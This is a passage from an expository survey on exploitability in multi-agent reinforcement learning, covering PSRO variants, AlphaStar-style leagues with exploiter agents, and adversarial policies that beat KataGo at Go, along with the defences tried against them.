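3. For each candidate, estimate what the population exploitability would be after adding it. One learner looks for the least exploitable mixture while another learns to beat that mixture.
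4. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, and also the response trained to beat its mixture.

The game from the rectified PSRO counterexample shows why random mixtures can help. When the population contains rock and paper, the restricted equilibrium plays only paper, and the best response is scissors. But if the meta-strategy plays paper between 60% and 70% of the time and rock otherwise, the best response is the fourth move. Adding scissors would leave population exploitability at 2/5, while adding the fourth move would reduce it to 0. One random mixture in ten falls in this range, so a pool of ten has about a 65% chance of producing the fourth move as a candidate.

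Errors in step 3 could favour a candidate that adds nothing. If the best mixture hardly uses the new policy, a low estimate probably means that the second learner failed to find the mixture's weakness. The method corrects for this by raising the estimate when the new policy has little weight and the second learner also does poorly against the old population.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in 13-card Goofspiel, giving each of them 153.6 million steps of play, including the steps that Global PSRO spends on evaluation:

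| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
| Shared-network PSRO with the AlphaRank solver | 0.132 |
| PSRO with the diversity bonus and equal weights | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSRO with the restricted equilibrium | 0.193 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 |

The second method, NeuPL, represents the whole population with one network. AlphaRank weights policies by how often they would survive in long-run competition. NeuPL was ahead of Global PSRO after 19.2 million steps (0.244 against 0.305) but then improved more slowly. The diversity bonus helped PSRO with three of the four solvers and slightly hurt it with the fourth, the restricted equilibrium.

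The Goofspiel figures are estimates, which come out too high when a learner fails to find the best mixture and too low when one fails to find the best response. Global PSRO might also benefit from choosing its policies with the same kind of estimate later used to score them. However, it also did better in Leduc poker and liar's dice, where exact calculation is practical. The exception was Kuhn poker, where PSRO with the restricted equilibrium did about as well or slightly better. Kuhn poker is so small that the restricted game soon resembles the full one.

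In further tests, most of the benefit disappeared when Zhang and colleagues chose a candidate at random or trained only one. Replacing the learned estimates with exact values helped only modestly, so the estimates were good enough to guide the choice in these games.

### Responses written as code

The next response can also come from a language model instead of reinforcement learning. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each response as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current meta-strategy or a summary of how they play. In the simplest version, the model writes the program once. A second version lets it revise a losing program up to ten times, and a third runs a large evolutionary search over many variants. After 20 rounds, the result is a meta-strategy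 over programs that people can read.

Hennes and colleagues first tested the method in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. The table gives net wins per match:

| Method | Average result | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Code with revisions | 160 | 38 |
| Code with evolutionary search | 51 | 25 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |
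| Language model predicting every throw | 193 | 67 |
| Contextual regret minimisation, from an earlier study | 165 | 16 |

The code-writing versions did far better than PSRO with neural networks, but regret minimisation did better still on both measures. Information about the opponents was essential. When the prompt left it out, the model's programs still averaged 135, but lost by 614 to the opponent they did worst against.

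One of the best programs combined 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw. It weighted each by the fifth power of its recent success, so it could switch quickly to whichever was working. It also estimated how the opponent might be predicting its own throws and tried to stay one step ahead. The code is readable, so a developer can inspect these rules directly. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen material about rock-paper-scissors programs in its training. However, the model still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents in each round.

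In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the version with evolutionary search won 49 chips on average from three opponents, compared with 40 for a near-equilibrium policy from CFR+. The opponents were that CFR+ policy, a player who always calls and one who folds whenever possible. Most of the advantage came from matches against the player who always calls. The version with evolutionary search lost 4 chips per match to the CFR+ policy.

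Hennes and colleagues call an agent's largest loss to any opponent on the panel "within population exploitability", but the panel's opponents are fixed. If one of the rock-paper-scissors programs chooses each throw by applying a fixed rule to the match history, an opponent that knows which program it is facing and has its code can calculate every throw in advance and win all 1,000 throws.

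## Leagues with exploiter agents

In PSRO, each new policy is both a training opponent for later policies and a candidate for the final mixture. A league gives these jobs to different agents. Main agents learn to beat every opponent, while exploiters only look for weaknesses in a particular agent or population. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

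In StarCraft II, two players collect resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and sees enemy units only when they are near the player's own. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and thousands of steps in a game. A learner that started with random play would almost never carry out a complicated strategy well enough to win. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained a network to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. This imitation policy ranked above 84% of human players, and every agent in the league started from it.

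### Three kinds of agent

For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all learning at the same time. It also saved frozen copies of them as later opponents, and had almost 900 copies by the end of training.

| | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | Current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and saved main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
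| **Main exploiter** | Current main agents, and their saved versions if the current ones are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
| **League exploiter** | All saved players | After beating all saved players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of saves, at random |

If a main exploiter finds an early attack that the main agents cannot stop, the league saves a copy of the exploiter, and the main agents keep playing against it in training until they learn a defence. Meanwhile, the exploiter restarts from the imitation policy, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness. League exploiters instead look for strategies that no saved player can beat.

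An exploiter does not have to be robust, because nobody will use it as the finished agent. DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter that always plays paper is a good training partner for an agent that plays rock too often, although it would lose every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. A strategy that plays all three moves with equal probability is robust, but it would only break even on average against the same agent, so its results would not expose the agent's overuse of rock.

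AlphaStar's exploiters seem to have been specialists. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. The league contained more exploiters than main agents, which gave exploiters more chances to form cycles, but not enough to explain a 15,000-fold difference.

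### Choosing opponents by win rate

Ordinary fictitious self-play matches an agent equally often with every past policy, so it wastes many games on opponents that the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar's league used prioritised fictitious self-play instead. A learning agent A meets saved player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ over C of f(P[A beats C])

where C runs over all the candidate opponents and f turns a win rate into a weight. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly when p is larger. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents at the agent's own level.

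Suppose the candidates are three saved players that the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. The table shows each player's weight, with its share of the games in brackets:

| Agent's win rate | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 (7%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.09 (21%) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 (33%) | 0.25 (23%) | 0.25 (58%) |
| 0.1 | 0.90 (60%) | 0.81 (76%) | 0.09 (21%) |

Main exploiters training against saved main agents used the weighting x(1 − x), as did struggling main agents. An exploiter that has just returned to the imitation policy may lose nearly every game to the current main agents and learn little from them, so older versions that it can sometimes beat are more useful opponents.

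Equal weighting can also lead an agent to ignore a rare exploit, even one that always works. Suppose a league has 100 saved players. The agent wins 60% of its games against 99 of them but always loses to the last, which uses an unusual early attack. Learning a defence would raise the agent's win rate against this attack to 90%, but spending resources on the defence would lower its win rate against everyone else to 59%. With equal weights, its average win rate would fall from 59.4% to 59.3%, so training would not favour the defence, and an outsider who discovered the attack could win every game.

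With f(x) = (1 − x)², the player with the unusual attack appears in about 6% of training games instead of 1%. At those weights, learning the defence raises the agent's average win rate from 56% to 61%. Once the agent has learned the defence, that player's share drops below 0.1%, so the agent might forget it. The league therefore keeps updating its win-rate estimates, and main agents reserve some of their games for opponents they have stopped beating.

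Vinyals and colleagues describe the (1 − x)^p rule as a smooth approximation to maximising an agent's lowest score instead of its average. But that lowest score is only over the saved players, not against a best responder.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a simplified setup with one map, only Protoss players and at most 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of what each agent received in the full run. They first trained main agents alone, then added main exploiters, and finally league exploiters:

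| League | Test Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

If the test used the same formula as AlphaStar's internal ratings, which has e in place of 10, the Elo gains represent smaller improvements in win rate than the same gains would in chess. The full gain of 284 points would then correspond to winning about 67% of games, compared with 84% on the chess scale.

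Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Each side picks one of its agents before a game, using the equilibrium mixture for this choice, and the measure is the first league's expected win rate:

RPP = Σ over i and j of p(i) · P(i beats j) · q(j)

Here p and q are the two leagues' equilibrium mixtures. Suppose one league has an agent that always plays rock and another that always plays paper, and the second league has both of these plus one that always plays scissors. Counting a draw as half a win, the smaller league does best by using paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, and scores 33%. Against another league with only rock and paper, it would score 50%. Its agents are the same in both cases, so a high score may mean only that the other league lacks the right counter-strategy.

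Exploiters can also raise this measure without improving the main agents, because the league's mixture can include the exploiters. The Elo gain is therefore better evidence that the exploiters made the main agents stronger, although it measures strength against a fixed set of test agents. This set included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies and some of the weaker players from the full league.

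A second experiment compared ways of choosing opponents for main agents alone. For each method, Vinyals and colleagues recorded the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training:

| Method | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play, half each | 1,540 | 71% |

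Self-play alone produced an agent with almost as high an Elo rating as the combination did, but this agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Comparing Elo ratings alone would have missed most of this difference. The two fictitious methods forgot less than self-play but learned more slowly.

The league also depended heavily on data from human games. In the same simplified setup, an agent trained without any human data reached a test Elo of only 149. Without that data, exploiters would have had to discover the game's strategies themselves and would probably have found far fewer weaknesses.

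### Weaknesses that the league did not find

Like any learned responder, a main exploiter gives only a lower bound on the main agents' exploitability. AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over the course of training, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. The decline could also mean that the exploiters could no longer learn enough before their next reset. Later work on StarCraft II gives some support to this second explanation.

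Vinyals and colleagues also tested AlphaStar against people on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking system. The final agents won 61 of 90 games and earned Grandmaster ratings with all three races, placing them above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played anonymously, and an earlier round of testing ended early because the account lost its anonymity. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

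The test therefore resembles play against a large panel of fixed opponents more than play against a best responder. If one opponent in fifty used a strategy that always beat AlphaStar, the strategy would account for fewer than two losses in 90 games on average, but a player who knew about it could use it every time.

The published games contain some signs of such weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive turrets. The paper also noted that AlphaStar rarely scouted its opponent. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) described a game in which AlphaStar ignored a worker that had disappeared from view, then lost to an early attack with workers and defensive buildings. The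 professional player Grzegorz Komincz, who had lost a series to an earlier version, also said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, made a more direct comparison between opponents inside and outside a league. They trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II with several methods, including an AlphaStar-style league, then froze the highest-rated agents and trained new exploiters against them with PPO. The table gives results for the left-hand and right-hand fighter:

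| Training method | Highest Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Starting policy, trained against the game's built-in opponent | not given | 99% / 99% |

At one stage of training, the league's left-hand main agent beat every right-hand agent in the league except the right-hand main agent. Its final version had the highest rating in the study, but an exploiter from outside the league won 94% of games against it. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then kicking low at the right moment.

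This shows that doing well inside a league does not guarantee robustness against opponents outside it. AlphaStar was not necessarily as exploitable, because the Street Fighter league was much smaller and had no human games to learn from, and the game's built-in opponent could beat most of the league's agents.

### Exploiters that cannot keep up

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Their league played only Zerg against Zerg and had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent improved, but after five days nearly all the agents relied on the same five kinds of unit. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which was never reset to the imitation policy, and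 they fell further behind as training went on.

Han and colleagues responded by giving exploiters better starting points. They trained six versions of the imitation policy on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and introduced three new kinds of exploiter:

- Specific exploiters start from one of these six versions.
- Evolutionary exploiters continue from whichever earlier evolutionary exploiter does best against the main agent.
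- Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continue from an earlier one that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If there is none, they start again from the imitation policy.

The new league used a much wider range of units. Its main agent lost only one game against three ranked human players, although two of them were not playing their usual race. Han and colleagues dropped league exploiters because these could not compete with the main agent. They suspected that an equal amount of extra self-play would have been just as useful, but did not test this. League exploiters did help in AlphaStar's own experiment, which was larger.

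Strong exploiters also caused problems. For a time, one walled off its base and then quickly built flying units, so the main agent learned to build anti-air defences whenever it saw a wall, even before it saw any flying units. This was sensible against that exploiter but could waste resources against other opponents. Han and colleagues also found that adding many similar evolutionary exploiters in quick succession disrupted the main agent's training.

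### Giving each exploiter a strategy to try

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, re-implemented AlphaStar with fewer resources and found that their exploiters, too, became less able to beat the main agent in the later stages of training. They suggested that searching the whole range of strategies had become too difficult, so in their system, ROA-Star, they assigned most exploiters a strategy to try.

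They took 193 strategies from human games, each described by its opening sequence of buildings and units and by totals for the whole game. At each restart, the league assigned an exploiter one of three tasks:

- In 30% of cases, the exploiter copies the current main agent and practises one of the strategies that the main agent wins with most often. It can then look for weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units.
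- In 50% of cases, it starts from the imitation policy and practises a strategy that the main agent does not yet carry out accurately. It earns a reward for each correct step in the opening until its first mistake.
- In 20% of cases, it searches freely, like AlphaStar's exploiters.

ROA-Star also trained a network to infer the opponent's strategy from what the agent could see, and rewarded agents for scouting when it improved these predictions. To measure the effect of each change, Huang and colleagues trained several versions for five days and compared the main agents' lowest win rates against one another:

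| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Re-implemented AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters assigned random strategies | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting rewards | 19% |
| With exploiters assigned selected strategies | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with selected strategies and opponent prediction | 50% |

Carefully chosen strategies helped more than randomly assigned ones, but better exploiters accounted for only part of the improvement. The agent also had to recognise an unusual strategy early enough to respond to it.

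Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and a re-implementation of AlphaStar for ten days, then tested each main agent against every saved player from both leagues. ROA-Star's lowest win rate was 44%, compared with 1% for the re-implemented AlphaStar. Its relative population performance was 78%, compared with 22%. However, ROA-Star's main agent had already trained against its own league's exploiters, while AlphaStar's had not faced them before. Huang and colleagues did not train a new exploiter against either finished agent. The original AlphaStar also trained for longer and with more resources than this re-implementation.

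The tests against people came closer to measuring exploitability. Three professional players each played 20 games against ROA-Star after its full 50 days of training, in two sessions a week apart. They could study recordings between games, and two of them chose to be paid according to their results. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the other two. Huang and colleagues concluded that the professionals had not found a strategy that could beat the agent consistently.

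This is less reassuring because ROA-Star took an early lead against all three professionals, and its win rate dropped as they learned more about it. The two players who finished level must therefore have won more games than they lost after falling behind. The professionals may still have been improving when the test ended. Twenty games are also too few to measure a win rate precisely, since a 10–10 result is compatible with a true win rate from about 30% to 70%.

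### League training in 2026

Some recent projects use the term "league" for training without exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones against their own earlier versions and a fixed pool of agents trained by other methods. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, these drones completed more of the course on average than drones trained by fictitious self-play, and their average lap was slightly faster (4.96 versus 5.06 seconds). In real races, they finished ahead of a Swiss champion pilot nearly every time.

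The comparison with fictitious self-play suggests that more varied opponents helped. However, the test opponents included agents trained by the same methods as the fixed pool, which gave the league-trained drones an advantage. Geles and colleagues did not train a new opponent to make these drones crash or lose.

Prioritised selection also remains in use. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for much the same reason as Vinyals and colleagues, which is to avoid games against opponents too weak or too strong to learn from. Murgoci and colleagues' poker agent, AlphaExploitem, instead trains partly against a fixed-size league ranked by Elo. A league that keeps only its highest-rated members could discard a useful exploiter, because an agent that beats the main agent but loses to most others would have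 a low rating.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses exploiters to train a learning rule instead of a single policy. In each of six rounds, the method freezes the rule and trains a new exploiter against it. The exploiter observes the learner's current policy and chooses its own after the learner updates. The method then finds the mixture of exploiters that is hardest for all earlier versions of the rule and includes it among the opponents for the next stage of training. Each exploiter learns to maximise its own payoff, but the method selects the mixture by how much the exploiters reduce the learner's payoff. These goals coincide in a zero-sum game but can differ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain from cooperation.

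*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) trains a league for a resource-sharing game, then tests the result with an exploiter from outside the league. At each of 100 steps, six agents choose whether to claim one unit of a resource. A lone claimant receives all of it, while several claimants share what is left after a fraction c is wasted. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far. Fair-minded agents that always give way are easy to exploit, because a single selfish agent can take everything.

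Savcı repeatedly trained a new selfish agent, added it to the pool and retrained the cooperative agents against the whole pool. He then froze the cooperative policy and trained another selfish agent against it. Selfish agents took on average 1.2 to 1.5 times their fair share, depending on c. With simpler adversarial training, they took 1.9 to 2.2 times.

The trained selfish agent made almost no claims for the first three quarters of the game and claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the others had little time left to retaliate. But when c was high, a simple script that claimed at every step took more than the trained agent. The trained agent could have followed the same script, so it had not found a best response. Savcı therefore tested the cooperative policy against both opponents and reported the worse result.

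## New exploiters against superhuman Go programs

Go is a demanding test of whether a program that beats every known opponent can also withstand one trained to beat it. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. Before each move it runs a tree search guided by a neural network, and its strength depends on the number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players.

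### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an exploiter, which they call an adversary, to beat it. They allowed themselves query access, so the exploiter could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The training works as follows:

1. The exploiter plays all its games against the frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because it should learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
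2. When the exploiter searches, it picks its own moves in the usual way. For KataGo's replies, it draws a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives in that position.
3. The exploiter starts with random play against an early version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

The predictions in step 2 are exact only if KataGo plays without search. Predicting a searching KataGo would mean running its whole search again at every such position, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Predictions without search were good enough, since full simulation brought no improvement against the finished exploiter's targets up to 128 visits.

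The first exploiter took only 20 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is a day of work by a V100 graphics processor). It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in 2020 also relied on scoring. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

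They repeated the training against the patched version, this time using 2,223 GPU-days. The new exploiter lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This exploiter won 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 97.3% against the original. It also won 72% of 50 games against the original with ten million visits, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The exploiter used 600 visits.

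If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo averages about 0.95 per game, which is close to the worst possible result for KataGo.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The exploiter beats KataGo and KataGo beats strong humans, but human amateurs beat the exploiter. Wang and colleagues were looking for a cycle of this kind. Without that requirement, training a better Go program would count as "exploiting" KataGo. Surveys of existing players miss such cycles.

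Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the exploiter loses to amateurs, and such a player would normally have no chance against either program. The exploiter was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

A person could adapt the method better than the exploiter could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the exploiter's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Using it against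 other programs didn't require the query access or the thousands of GPU-days that it took to find the weakness.

### How an exploiter becomes a fixed opponent

An exploiter is fitted only to the version of the program it trained against. It does not adapt when the developer changes the program, so a stored set of past exploiters is a set of fixed opponents. Training against this set raises the new version's lowest score against its members, but the score against a best responder may not change. The only way to test the new version against a fitted opponent is to freeze it and train another exploiter.

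In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new exploiters against three defences: training on known losing positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture. The table gives win rates for the old and new exploiters, each followed by the defended program's number of search visits. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues.

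| Defended program | Wins by an earlier exploiter | Wins by a new exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300 visits) | 81% (512 visits) |
| Program with a transformer network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Where the visits differ, the new exploiter had the harder task, since extra search usually helps the defender.

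A reader who saw only the middle column would conclude that all four programs were nearly safe. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a network that mixes convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the board, with transformer layers, which can relate distant points directly. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the "attack probability" was 70% for a purely convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. The new network evidently handles those positions better, but an exploiter trained against it might steer towards different ones.

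Stored exploiters remain useful for checking that a program has not forgotten an old defence.

### Training on known losing positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play training games from positions where a ring attack is under way. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. According to Tseng and colleagues, the original exploiter won 0% of its games against the defended program, but fine-tuning it against that program raised its win rate back to 92%.

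These exploiters' win rates depended on how much KataGo searched. One that Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo's December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from this exploiter's games to the training data, and by May the exploiter won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the exploiter in the second row of the table. It builds a larger, more oblong ring and still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

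Another exploiter found a weakness that depends on the superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, rather than on rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rule then prevents it from capturing one back. The exploiter won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a short summary of the study, Wu reported that the network's predictions did not change with the version of the superko rule in force. The rule affects the best move so rarely that the network had apparently never learned when it matters. After Wu added training examples, the same exploiter lost all 200 of its test games.

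### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers keep the share of such positions small to protect the program's strength in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence, starting from KataGo's 2022 network. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the exploiter until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached its training limit.

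After nine rounds, the defender beat all the exploiters it had trained against, although it rarely won every game against any of them. It kept its earlier defences because its training data still included games from every round. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the exploiter once more against this final version, the new exploiter won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

That exploiter had learned from all the earlier rounds, which an outsider could not have done. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another, starting from a checkpoint of Wang and colleagues' exploiter saved before it discovered the ring attack. The new exploiter found its own version of the attack and reached the 81% win rate shown in the table after 1,401 GPU-days of training, just under 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

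The meaning of this percentage depends on what one counts as the defender's compute. The total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for KataGo's original training, as well as the compute used for the earlier exploiters. The defender's own training over the nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days, while the exploiters' took 5,114, or 18 times as much. An outsider can therefore attack a finished program with a small fraction of the compute used to build it, but once an attack is known, learning to stop it takes much less compute than finding it did. Developers need the exploiter before they can train against it, so they have to train both sides or wait for somebody else to find the attack.

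The middle rounds also show that a failed attack can be misleading. The exploiters in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their targets once the targets had at least 16 visits, and a developer who stopped there might have thought the defence had worked. The ninth exploiter later beat all three targets, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier exploiters had probably got stuck refining the first attack that somewhat worked.

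The defence also weakened ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender.

### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which would fail for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, using only games it played against itself. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

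This program had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' exploiter beat it occasionally without further training and regularly after fine-tuning. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might be less vulnerable.

In this case, the attack took a lot of compute relative to the program's training. Fine-tuning the exploiter took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the 563 used to train the program. Including its original training, the exploiter used almost five times as much compute as the program it beat.

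### Did the defences make attacks harder?

A developer could reply, with good evidence, that no defence has to be perfect and that these ones made attacks require more compute and work less reliably. None of the exploiters that Tseng and colleagues trained against defended versions of KataGo matched the original exploiter's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. The newly trained exploiter that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and it had stopped improving in training. Another, which started from Wang and colleagues' finished exploiter, won 91% at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. Anyone who can run the extra search therefore gets real protection from these two. Training against a learned attacker has also partly protected language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that new attacks on the trained models succeeded much less often, but some still worked.

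However, changing the number of visits changes the defender's policy. Neither exploiter had trained against the defender with more than 512 visits, so at 4,096 each faced a policy it had not been fitted to. Training against a defender that searches more takes more compute per game, so the low win rates may partly reflect the testers' limited compute. The defender still had weaknesses when it searched more, because the ninth exploiter won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits after training against at most 512.

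An attack can still improve after its training stalls. Wang and colleagues' exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high search. The compute needed to attack KataGo also did not rise steadily with newer networks. Fine-tuning an exploiter against the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days, but fine-tuning a stronger one against the May 2024 network took only 293. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December 2023 run was slow because of its long training schedule and an unlucky choice of attack.

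They propose measuring a program's robustness by the least compute needed to train an exploiter that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the program does. As with Timbers and colleagues' measure of training effort, experiments can only give an upper bound. For a 50% win rate, the program's own training compute is a trivial upper bound, because an attacker could repeat that training to produce an equally strong opponent. An exploiter that wins most of its games after training with a tenth of that compute has found a specific weakness.

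Another of their standards is that a program should not make a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could have avoided. All the defended programs fail it. Against the ring attacks, an amateur would usually capture the small group inside the ring while there was still time. More search can reduce how often a program makes this mistake, but it uses a lot of computation to make up for the program's failure to recognise the danger.

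### Why the defences did not generalise

The exploiters' rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A human who knows how to beat one version almost certainly knows how to beat them all, but the defended networks had to learn each variation largely from scratch.

In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu attributes this to the number of possible situations. A ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may or may not contain an eye, an enclosed space that helps keep a group alive. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and other groups may be racing to capture or escape. Self-play covers ordinary fights of this complexity fairly well, but it rarely produces rings. Once an exploiter finds one weakness, its training does little to push it towards others, so each round of defence may remove only one or two weaknesses of many.

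Wu gives an example in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published around March 2026. Go players have a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false, and does not protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four corner points around it. The rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, because two apparently false eyes may then keep it alive. Humans also find this confusing at first, but most understand it after a few examples.

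Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never punish a shared mistake, so the program has little reason to explore these shapes. They argue mainly by elimination, since they did not train a comparable program by another method. They suggest trying policy-space response oracles, which might discover ring attacks during training. League training could do the same, although the Street Fighter experiment showed that an exploiter from outside a league can still win.

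They are also somewhat hopeful because defending against any known attack takes few resources. If training exploiters took fewer resources, a developer could collect many more of them, and the network might eventually learn the general idea. Wu's account of the number of possible situations is a reason to doubt this. Nine rounds were too few to settle the question, especially since nearly all the exploiters descended from the same one.

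### KataGo since 2025

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to misjudge, because its training includes many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features can always defeat the network. The improvement applies to known positions, and new exploiters have repeatedly found others. Tseng and colleagues attacked no network newer than May 2024, so their win rates do not measure how often a new exploiter would beat today's KataGo.

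KataGo adopted a transformer design in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, describes significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The new networks may still be vulnerable despite their better ordinary play, since KataGo was already superhuman when Wang and colleagues beat it, but the failure of Tseng and colleagues' much weaker transformer does not prove that they are.

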